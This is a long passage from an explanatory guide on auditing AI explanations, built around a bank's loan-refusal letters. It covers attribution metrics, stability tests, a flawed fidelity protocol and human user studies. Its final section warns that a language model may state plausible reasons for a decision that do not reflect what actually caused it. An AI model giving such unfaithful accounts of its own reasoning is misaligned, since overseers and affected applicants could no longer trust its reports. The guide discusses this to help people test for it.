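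Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the maps improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the model. A second filter, which also thickens the highlighted areas, improved the scores in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to fix some of its problems, had the same weakness, with improvements in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

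Blurred maps remove pixels in clumps, which destroys whole parts of an object. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71 percent accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 percent. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so clumping may explain some of the two methods' success.

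Like F-Fidelity, ROAR tests a model other than the one that refused the applicant. If missed payments and high debt usually occur together, a model retrained without data on missed payments can rely on debt instead and lose little accuracy, even if the original relied heavily on missed payments. ROAR is better suited to research on explanation methods than to checking a particular bank's letters.

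### Models whose reasons are known

The strongest control is a model whose reasons the auditor already knows, such as the loan table. All eight scores are visible, so the auditor can work out the correct letter for every applicant, then check whether the bank's software writes that letter and whether the test distinguishes it from an incorrect one.

Some larger benchmarks score explanations against the formula that generated the training data. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that a trained model may not follow that formula, because models that fit the same data can rely on different features. An explanation could then lose marks for describing the model accurately. Building the model by hand avoids this problem.

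In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) train their models but derive the correct explanations from how each model responds to controlled changes in its input. For images, they use silhouettes of artificial birds made of six parts, such as a beak and wings, and remove one part at a time. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. For a time-series model, they turn the birds' outlines into sequences of numbers, and for a tabular model, they use three invented features.

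The table gives results for five of their nine methods. The score is the overlap between the importance a method assigns and the true importance, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
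| RISE (hides random parts of the input) | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

The low image scores are a reason for caution about methods in common use. The tabular results are harder to interpret. In those tests, the true importance of a feature is the change in the model's output when the feature falls by one hundredth of its range, which is almost exactly what the gradient measures. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients instead compare the input with a reference of zero, which may be far from the input, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they calculated anything wrongly.

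The loan model's Shapley values raised the same problem, since whether they are correct depends on how the auditor interprets them. For refusal letters, the standard for correctness should be whatever the bank has claimed.

### Tests of the metrics themselves

Researchers have also tested many metrics at once. In 2020 Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychology to metrics for saliency maps and, as Shanklin and colleagues summarise it, found that the metrics did not all measure the same notion of fidelity. MetaQuantus, the software behind *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), makes small disturbances that should barely change a metric's results, and large ones that should change them. On small pictures of clothing, a common stability metric called max-sensitivity scored 0.64 out of 1, and two metrics of how simple an explanation is scored 0.54 and 0.52.

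*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), on health and well-being, excludes all existing fidelity metrics for post hoc explanations on the grounds that nobody has verified them. That seems too strict for a model with a few tabular inputs, where an auditor can verify a metric in an afternoon on a case with a known answer.

The largest recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), applied 13 explanation methods and 17 metrics to eight datasets and four models that read documents using their text, layout and appearance. Many differences between methods were too small to be statistically significant. Two metrics were useless in this setting. Monotonicity, here a yes-or-no check that the score moves steadily as features are removed, nearly always gave "no" because a little noise broke the pattern. Infidelity gave almost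 the same value to nearly every method. Infidelity did work on the loan model, where the auditor could try all seven combinations of features, so the failure may come from using random noise on inputs with many more features.

Several of the other faithfulness metrics agreed strongly with each other, and Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. Occlusion hides a small part of the document at a time and records how the score changes. Many of the metrics also hide parts of the document and record the change, and Saifullah and colleagues used the same replacement values for both, so the comparison somewhat favoured Occlusion. Occlusion may still be the right choice for claims about what happens when features are removed, but the result is weaker evidence for other kinds of claims.

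*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard record for each metric, including the evidence that it works, the conditions in which it fails and its known disagreements with other metrics. An auditor could attach this record to the results. For the monotonicity formula printed in *xai_evals*, the record would list as a known failure that the formula does not depend on the model.

### When an explanation should stay the same

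Once the test has passed these controls, the auditor can check whether the explanation is *stable*, meaning that it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Deciding what is relevant is hard, because a faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour does.

Suppose the bank treats debt of $20,000 or more as high. The model refuses two applicants who have missed payments, one owing $20,010 and the other $19,990. The first would need to clear both the high debt and the missed payments to be approved, while the second would need to clear only the missed payments. Their letters should therefore differ, even though their applications are almost identical, but a stability metric would give the letters a lower score for this difference. The auditor should instead compare pairs of applicants who get the same decision and for whom clearing the same features has the same effect.

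Max-sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation across a set of slightly altered inputs. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) tested such metrics on cases where the true stability is known. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* extended the two tests to more metrics, and only the local Lipschitz estimate passed both.

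**Repeated runs.** Many explainers work from random samples, so running them twice on the same application can give two answers. Suppose the bank's software estimates Shapley values from 25 randomly chosen orders of switching on features, and its letters name the two highest values. Missed payments add 40 points in every order where they come before high debt, and nothing otherwise. If they come first in 13 of the 25 orders, the values are:

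- missed payments: 13 × 40 / 25 = 20.8
- short credit history: 20.0
- high debt: 12 × 40 / 25 = 19.2

The letter lists missed payments and short credit history. If high debt comes first more often in another run, the letter will list high debt and short credit history instead. With 25 orders, either missed payments or high debt always gets more than 20 and the other gets less, so the software never writes the correct letter, which would list both. Using 2,501 orders would bring the values closer to 20, but the letter would still be wrong.

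On its own, a stability test can only give reasons to distrust an explanation, because a stable explanation can still be wrong. If the bank started from the same random numbers every time, its letter would be perfectly stable but still wrong, like the website button. In the document study by Saifullah and colleagues, attention rollout ranked first for stability but was not among the top four methods for faithfulness.

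**A different background sample.** Some explainers compare an applicant with a background sample of people, so their results also depend on who is in that sample. For the applicant with all three features, the Shapley values of missed payments and high debt are each 20 times the share of the sample that has neither missed payments nor high debt. The value of a short credit history is 20 times the share without a short history. Here are two possible samples of 25 people from the same records.

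| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| People with neither missed payments nor high debt | 16 | 14 |
| People without a short credit history | 14 | 16 |
| Value of missed payments | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| Value of high debt | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| Value of short credit history | 11.2 | 12.8 |

Sample A leads to the correct letter, but Sample B puts short credit history first. The two samples differ by only a couple of people in each row, and AI Verify's example command uses 25 background rows. A larger sample would help if the true shares differed. It would not settle which population to sample from, and that choice often changed the leading reason in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

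### The Madagascar protocol

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) combines stability and faithfulness in one score. The researchers had used SHAP and LIME to explain predictions about food security in Madagascar and found that nearly identical inputs often got different explanations. The controls above reveal a serious fault in their protocol, although it looks ready to use.

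The data cover 23 regions from 2010 to 2023, with 253 records, 83 features and four levels of chronic malnutrition. The researchers trained a random forest, an XGBoost model (both built from many decision trees) and a neural network, and audited explanations for 30 test records. They calculated three scores:

- **Robustness:** add slight random noise to the input ten times, measure how far the explanation moves each time, and subtract the average from 1. A score of 1 means that it did not move.
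- **Fidelity:** replace the features the explanation ranks highest with their averages, divide the change in the prediction by the original prediction, and subtract the result from 1. Repeat for the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features, and average.
- **Trust Score:** the average of the other two, unless the user chooses different weights.

The protocol sets no pass mark for any of them.

| Model | Explainer | Robustness | Fidelity, top 3 replaced | Fidelity, top 82 replaced | Trust Score |
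|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.757 | 0.850 |
| Random forest | LIME | 0.700 | 0.875 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| XGBoost | LIME | 0.658 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.694 | 0.839 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.738 | 0.984 | 0.734 | 0.812 |

Ralinirina and colleagues' fidelity score is the wrong way round. They write that a score near 1 means the top features noticeably shift the prediction, but by their formula it means the prediction hardly moved. On the loan model, changing the features named in the correct letter, missed payments and high debt, lowers the risk from 70 to 30, so that letter scores 1 − 40/70 = 0.43. The letter naming missed payments and short credit history scores 0.71, and a letter naming the applicant's postcode, which the model doesn't use, scores a perfect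 1. Running the protocol on a model whose reasons are known would have revealed the error.

The error changes the conclusions. For the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by less than 2 percent, while replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16 percent. Yet the paper calls LIME's three features genuinely important and gives LIME the higher Trust Score. Reversing the fidelity score puts SHAP ahead, by 0.47 to 0.43.

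The highest robustness score, 0.978, is also suspect. For some records, SHAP gave every XGBoost feature a value of zero. The researchers added a tiny constant to every SHAP value so that they could still calculate the score. This turned each row of zeros into a row of equal values. An explanation that is all zeros before and after the noise therefore gets a perfect robustness score of 1, even though it doesn't show which features mattered.

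XGBoost's flat fidelity of 0.620 has at least two possible explanations. The researchers attribute it to overconfidence, with the prediction shifting by a similar amount whichever features they remove. But the same numbers would appear if the prediction depended almost entirely on the top three features and the other 79 added nothing. Replacing three random features would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the protocol doesn't include that control.

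Ralinirina and colleagues are right that an accurate model can have useless explanations. All three original models scored above 0.99 on AUC, a measure of how well a model separates the classes, yet the rows of zeros still appeared. They also acknowledge that random noise does not represent real changes well, since a drought is not a random disturbance of rainfall. An auditor could use the robustness test as one check among several, but should not use the Trust Score until someone corrects the formula. Even then, high stability could make up for low faithfulness because the score averages them.

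### When explainers disagree, and when they agree

Two explainers often give different reasons for the same decision, which researchers call the *disagreement problem*. In the document study, Integrated Gradients attributed one classifier's decisions mostly to the text of a page, while raw attention, which uses the network's attention weights, attributed them mostly to the image, where it placed up to 80 percent of the top features. A bank whose explainers disagreed like this could send quite different letters about the same refusal, depending on which explainer it used.

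Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022, in a study that included interviews with data scientists. They found that explanation methods often disagree and that practitioners tend to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as preferring the method with the better theory or the explanation that fits their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors explanations that sound plausible, and it lets a bank pick whichever reasons are most convenient. It is better to test both letters against the bank's claim, although sometimes neither will pass.

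Lenders can buy software that produces reasons for refusal. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to test tools from seven companies on credit models. They checked whether the tools identified features that mattered to the model, and whether the results were consistent and would be useful to applicants. Some tools gave reliable information about the models, but none was best for every purpose. This is encouraging for lenders with complex models, but a bank still needs to run its own test, because a tool that works well on one model may not work well on another. Shanklin and colleagues note that FinRegLab judged the reasons by different criteria from their own.

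Agreement between explainers can be just as misleading. For example, an explainer in the style of LIME could fit a formula with one fixed number per feature to the loan model's eight scores, counting each score equally. The average risk is 60 percent with missed payments and 40 percent without, so missed payments get 20 points. The same calculation gives 20 points each to high debt and short credit history. These numbers equal the Shapley values for the applicant with all three features.

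Two methods now agree perfectly, but both give each feature a single number, so neither can show that clearing the missed payments alone would not lower the risk. An auditor who wants to check their result should use a method that works differently, such as resubmitting the application with each combination of features cleared.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Banks retrain their models, and a new model can be just as accurate as the old one but use different features. Suppose that everyone in a bank's records who has missed payments also has high debt, and vice versa. One model adds 40 points for missed payments and ignores debt, while another adds 40 points for high debt and ignores missed payments. Both give everyone in the records the same score, so no accuracy test on those records can tell the models apart.

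The first model's letters should name missed payments and the second's should name high debt. Both letters are faithful. An auditor who saw the reasons change after retraining might wrongly blame the explanation software for a real change in the model. The auditor can check by testing each letter against the model that produced it. If both pass, the reasons differ because the models differ.

The bank should still be told about such changes, because they affect applicants. An applicant might follow advice based on the first model and clear their missed payments, but still owe the same debt and be refused when they reapply after the bank has switched to the second model. A letter that gives such advice should make clear that the advice applies to the model the bank used for that decision.

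### A minimum set of controls

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone reporting an attribution include at least one scrambling check, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. These are a sensible start, but the Madagascar protocol shows that a metric can be wrong, so an audit also needs random explanations and a model whose reasons are known. For refusal letters, the auditor could run these controls in order.

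| Control | What failure looks like | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Run the test on the loan table or another model with known reasons | A wrong letter scores as well as the correct one | The test is faulty or does not match the claim. Fix it before going on |
| Run the bank's software on the same model | The software writes the wrong letter | The explainer, or the rule that turns its numbers into a letter, does not suit the claim |
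| Score random letters of the same length on the bank's model | The real letters do no better | The letters carry no useful information, or the test can't detect it on this model |
| Shuffle the training outcomes and refit the model | The letters stay the same although the model's behaviour has changed | The letters do not depend on what the model learned |
| Run the explainer again with new random numbers | The named reasons change | There are too few samples, or the top reasons are tied |
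| Draw a new background sample from the same population | The named reasons change | The sample is too small, or the values are too close to rank |
| Compare similar applicants for whom the model behaves the same way | The named reasons differ | The explainer is reacting to irrelevant details |
| Use a second explainer that works differently | The named reasons differ | At least one letter may be wrong, or the two methods measure different things. Test both against the claim |
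| Retrain the model to the same accuracy | The named reasons change, but each letter passes on its own model | The models use different features. Tell the bank, but do not count it against the explainer |

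## Testing whether people can use the explanation

Suppose the bank's letters pass all of these controls. An applicant with missed payments, high debt and a short credit history reads, "We refused your application because of missed payments and high debt." They catch up on the payments and reapply with the same debt, and the bank refuses them again. The letter was faithful to the model, but it didn't make clear that fixing only one problem wouldn't change the decision. More tests on the model would not have revealed this, because the problem lies in how people read the letter.

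### How rarely researchers ask people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database for papers on explainable AI. Of the 18,254 they found, they counted 128, or 0.7 percent, that tested explanations with people. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126.)

The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and treated the rest as having no human study. They did not search for "user study", a common name for this kind of test. They point out that even a tenfold undercount would make the share only 7 percent. But an earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found a share of about one in five. *Cognitive Decision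 Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a preregistered review, found 229 reports of experiments with human participants.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found a similar imbalance in February 2025 when it reviewed research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products. Researchers were much more likely to check whether a system met their specifications than whether it worked as intended in the real world. CSET cautions that other research areas may differ.

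### From ratings to decisions

The easiest way to test a letter is to ask readers how clear, helpful or trustworthy they found it. Poor ratings are useful, because an applicant who finds a letter baffling may stop reading. Good ratings are much less informative. The false letter that blames a short credit history would probably get them, because it is brief and believable. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) warns against relying on such ratings to predict how people will perform with an AI system.

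Comprehension questions, such as "Which factors led to the refusal?", have right and wrong answers. They can expose confusing wording, but the false letter could pass them, as well as the comprehension checks in the Australian standard and the UK framework. Even with a true letter, a reader can copy "missed payments and high debt" without realising that removing only one of these factors would not reverse the refusal.

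*Forward simulation* tests whether people who have studied some of a model's decisions, with explanations, can predict what it will do on new inputs. The researcher scores their predictions against the model's output, so a false explanation is likely to lower their scores. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested explanations in a real self-driving car and found that they helped the driver predict what the car would do and adjust to it.

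Raw scores on this test can overstate how much an explanation helps. The loan model refuses six of the eight types of applicant, so a participant who always predicted "refuse" would be right for 75 percent of the types. People can also guess well from common sense. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict the results of a blood alcohol formula. Those who had seen counterfactuals got 63.6 percent of new cases right, compared with 59.0 percent for those who had seen no explanations, so the counterfactuals added less than five points. Forward simulation is also limited because someone can predict a model's mistakes perfectly and still agree with them.

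A more practical task is to choose a change that would alter the decision. The researcher offers several changes, the participant picks one, and the researcher submits the amended application to the model. This is close to what a refused applicant needs to do, but the results can still mislead because picking the right change in a survey is much easier than making it. Kenny and colleagues describe a Japanese study of loan refusals in which people were less willing to act on advice that demanded larger changes. They propose multiplying the benefit of advice by the chance that people follow it. For example, if advice works for 80 percent of those who follow it but only half of applicants would follow it, 40 in 100 applicants succeed. Advice that works for 50 percent of those who follow it is better by this measure if 90 percent would follow it, since 45 in 100 then succeed.

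In the strongest design, people make the decision themselves, with advice from a model that is sometimes wrong. One group sees the advice with explanations, and the other sees only the advice. *Over-reliance* means following the model when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Total accuracy is a poor measure of whether people can use an explanation. In the invented results below, bank staff review 100 loan decisions, 80 of which the model got right.

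| | Model's advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that staff accept | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice that staff overrule | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 | 80 |

The explanations raise accuracy by six points, but staff now catch only 4 of the model's 20 errors, down from 10. The explanations have made staff more willing to agree with the model, whether it is right or wrong. If the model were right only half the time and staff behaved in the same way, the explanations would lower accuracy from 65 percent to 57.5 percent. A test should therefore include some wrong advice and report separate results for when the model is right and when it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice,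 so the study could not detect over-reliance.

### What controlled experiments have found

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The researchers gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them how likely each of three possible causes was. Each clinician was asked to judge two cases alone, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

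Clinicians working alone were 73.0 percent accurate. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this warning, a clinician would have had to recognise what the highlighted area meant, infer that the model was reacting to age, and then discount its advice.

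The heatmaps reduced the damage from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps might have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse. That range is too wide to conclude that heatmaps are useless, but the study does show that nobody should assume they are an adequate safeguard.

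The closest trial to the loan example comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit decisions and paid them for correctly judging whether each was right. The first group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, but no explanation of how it used them. The second saw only the factors the algorithm had considered and how important each was. The third saw those factors with some background on the data, and the fourth also saw the exact rule behind the decision. The last three columns give differences from the first group in percentage points.

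| | List of data | Factors used | Factors and background | Factors, background and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged decisions correctly, all five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted over-reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that a relevant factor was ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
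| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The people who saw the exact rule, the most faithful explanation of the four, were the worst at noticing when the rule was bad. In one scenario, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £280,000 because it ignored their income. Only 31 percent of those shown the rule challenged that refusal. Belton and colleagues suggest that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense, though the trial wasn't designed to test this.

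The trial had no group without an explanation, so it compares explanations only with each other. Its overall score also gives a lot of weight to catching errors, since three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals. A participant who challenged every refusal would have scored 80 percent. Participants evidently weren't doing this, as 94 percent of the first group accepted the one correct refusal. The bank's refusal letter has a different purpose, which is to tell applicants which factors counted. The trial is encouraging for that purpose, because people who saw the factors were much better at naming the most important one.

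Reviews of many experiments suggest that explanations usually add little to the model's advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. People did better with explained advice than with no help, but in a comparison covering 7,706 participants, explanations brought only small gains over the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

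Results in medicine are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

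Results are more favourable for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized gain, and the gain was larger where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). However, that comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

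### When explanations help

These averages include some clear successes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that results vary because an explanation can improve a decision only if it contains useful information the person doesn't already have. It reanalyses two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to identify deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and the explanations hardly helped because they offered little that readers couldn't already see. The paper recommends first running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people lack.

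In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave people information they almost certainly lacked. They trained a decision tree on their model's mistakes to tell users where the model was likely to be wrong and why. When people predicted incomes, information about the AI's performance improved their results, and explanations of its strengths and weaknesses helped them trust it to the right degree. This approach seems promising for bank staff who can overrule a model, since knowing when to doubt a score is more useful to them than knowing how the model calculated it.

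An explanation can help even when the AI's advice is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, some people whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one after seeing the explanation of an incorrect AI prediction, apparently because it prompted them to think again.

Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't have the same effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar for people given neutral explanations but lower for those given explanations designed to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to let a bank choose between letters by how convincing they sound.

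### A test for the loan notice

The bank has already claimed that its model would have approved an applicant who cleared the features named in the letter. It now needs a claim about readers. Suppose it adds two sentences to the letter: "You would need to clear both. Clearing only one would not have changed our decision." It then claims that applicants who read the new letter are better than those who read the old one at telling which changes would get them the loan.

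The auditor should confirm that the letter is faithful before recruiting participants. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *A Case for Compositional and Contextual Validation of XAI Building Blocks*, argue for validating the technical parts of an explanation system separately from what users see. Otherwise, if readers do badly, the auditor won't know whether the wording or the reasons are at fault.

To test the claim, each participant imagines having all three adverse features, reads one of the letters and says whether the bank would approve them if they made a given set of changes and nothing else. Only two of the seven possible sets of changes lead to approval (clearing missed payments and high debt, or clearing all three features). If the auditor drew from the seven at random, a participant who always answered "no" would be right 71 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore use the two successful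 sets in half of the questions, so that always giving the same answer scores 50 percent.

The choice of control group also depends on the claim. The auditor compares the new letter with the old one to show that it is an improvement, or with a refusal that gives no reasons to show that a letter helps at all. Giving another group the false letter about credit history is also worthwhile, because if its readers did as well as readers of the true one, the test would not be measuring the effect of the letter's content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which clinicians saw shuffled explanations without being told that these were faulty. The auditor should correct the false information after the test.

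Suppose 60 percent of people answer correctly with the old letter and the bank hopes for 70 percent with the new one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

Using 1.96 gives the test at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists. Using 0.84 gives it 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 356, so a sensible target is about 355 people per group, each giving one answer.

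Smaller improvements take far more people to detect. A rise from 60 to 65 percent would take nearly 1,500 per group. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives a target of 2,215 per group for detecting a five-point difference from 50 percent, with a correction for three comparisons.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people the auditor must recruit, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because a careful reader tends to get all of them right. If each person answered four questions and the correlation between one person's answers was 0.2, the auditor would need 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many answers. Each group would then need 568 answers instead of 355, which means 142 people instead of 89.

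The auditor must also decide in advance what counts as failure. With 355 people per group and results of 60 and 70 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement runs from 3 to 17 points. The bank could then say that the new letter helps, but not that it helps by at least 10 points, or even 5. The bank would need about 1,410 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing an improvement of more than 5 points if the true improvement is 10.

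An improvement may also not be enough. With a score of 70 percent, three readers in ten still misjudge what would get them the loan. If the bank had promised that at least 80 percent would understand, the new letter would fail despite being better than the old one. People may act on such a letter for years, so it seems right to require both an improvement and a minimum score.

The participants should resemble the bank's applicants, including people who have trouble reading official letters. Online panels are convenient, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers tended to benefit less from AI help than other participants, so results from a panel may not apply to applicants.

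### Testing with staff and auditors

Bank staff and auditors do different jobs with an explanation than applicants do, so each audience needs its own test.

| Reader | Task | Comparison | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Tell which changes would lead to an approval | The old letter, or a refusal without reasons | Too small an improvement, or too many readers still wrong |
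| Employee who can overrule the model | Decide applications, including some the model gets wrong | The model's score without an explanation | The employee accepts more of the model's errors |
| Auditor | Find false letters in a mixed batch | The same kind of batch without the explanation tool | The auditor misses too many false letters or flags too many true ones |

Researchers can usually recruit only a few auditors, so each has to examine many cases. The researcher might give each auditor 50 letters, 10 of them false, and count the false letters found and the true letters wrongly flagged. Both counts are necessary, because an auditor who flagged all 50 would find every false letter. The conclusions would apply mainly to auditors like those in the test, however many letters each one read.

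When people use explanations to correct a model, a test can measure how accurate the corrected model is. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to adjust a model's training data. Those who saw explanations of both the data and the model ended up with more accurate retrained models than those who saw only one kind.

A test can also measure outcomes other than accuracy, such as fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns that judging people and AI by accuracy alone can encourage unfair decisions. A lender might check whether staff overrule the model equally often for comparable applicants from different groups.

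### Language models as stand-ins for people

Recruiting 710 people every time the bank rewrites a letter would be slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models to answer in their place. Earlier, researchers proposed training a simple program on the information in each explanation and measuring how well it did the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey, concluded that such programs could help researchers choose which explanations to test on people but could not replace those tests, partly because the programs would not share people's cognitive biases.

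*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models in place of the human participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but agreement varied between models and depended on settings such as memory.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* is a much larger test. Kenny and colleagues adapted five human studies for 14 language models. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that a model put the explanations in the same order as people did and −1 means that it reversed the order. The average was 0.65, and it varied by task:

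| Human study | Average correlation, 14 models |
|---|---|
| Explanations of film recommendations | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to make predictions | 0.71 |
| Using AI advice to classify people's incomes | 0.67 |
| Improving a model | 0.57 |
| Advice to refused loan applicants | 0.51 |

Three of these studies ranked only three conditions each, so their correlations are easy to overrate. A random order of three conditions correlates positively with the human order half the time, and a model that scores 0.5 may have put the wrong explanation first. The teaching study is more convincing because eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, and only two or three would be expected to do so by chance. But a model that does well on one task can fail on another. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order for teaching but scored −0.5 for improving a model.

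The loan result would matter most to a bank, but it is harder to interpret. The original materials were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues used different loan data and measured whether each model was less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes. People showed this tendency only moderately, so a model that shows it very strongly, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet with a score of 0.76, may be less like a human applicant than a model with a lower score.

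Language models can also be too good at the task. In a second advice task Kenny and colleagues tried, classifying short biographies, the models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. The same could happen with the loan notice. A language model might work out from the old letter that both problems had to be fixed, even though many applicants would miss this. The auditor would then see no difference between the letters and might advise the bank to keep the worse one.

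Asking a model more times doesn't solve this. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses were enough to recover 93 percent of the comparisons in a model's full results, but this shows only that the model's answers are stable. They present the method as a supplement to user testing. A bank with ten draft letters could reasonably use several language models to find wording that even the models misinterpret, then test the two or three best drafts on people.

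## Testing the reasons a language model gives

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads the application, makes the decision and adds, "I refused this application because of the missed payments." The bank no longer needs SHAP or a rule for turning numbers into a letter. But language models learn from human writing, including the reasons people give for their decisions, so the model could write an equally convincing sentence whatever had caused the refusal. The plausibility of its explanation is therefore very weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

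AI Verify has no technical explainability test for generative AI, so an auditor has to use one from research. Most of the available tests work like the earlier ones, by changing something and checking whether the model responds as its explanation implies.

### Reasoning before the answer, reasons after it

*Stated reasoning* is a language model's written account of how it reached an answer. It may come before the answer, as a *chain of thought*, or afterwards, when someone asks for reasons. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so stated reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first. Reasons given afterwards may still correctly describe what influenced the answer.

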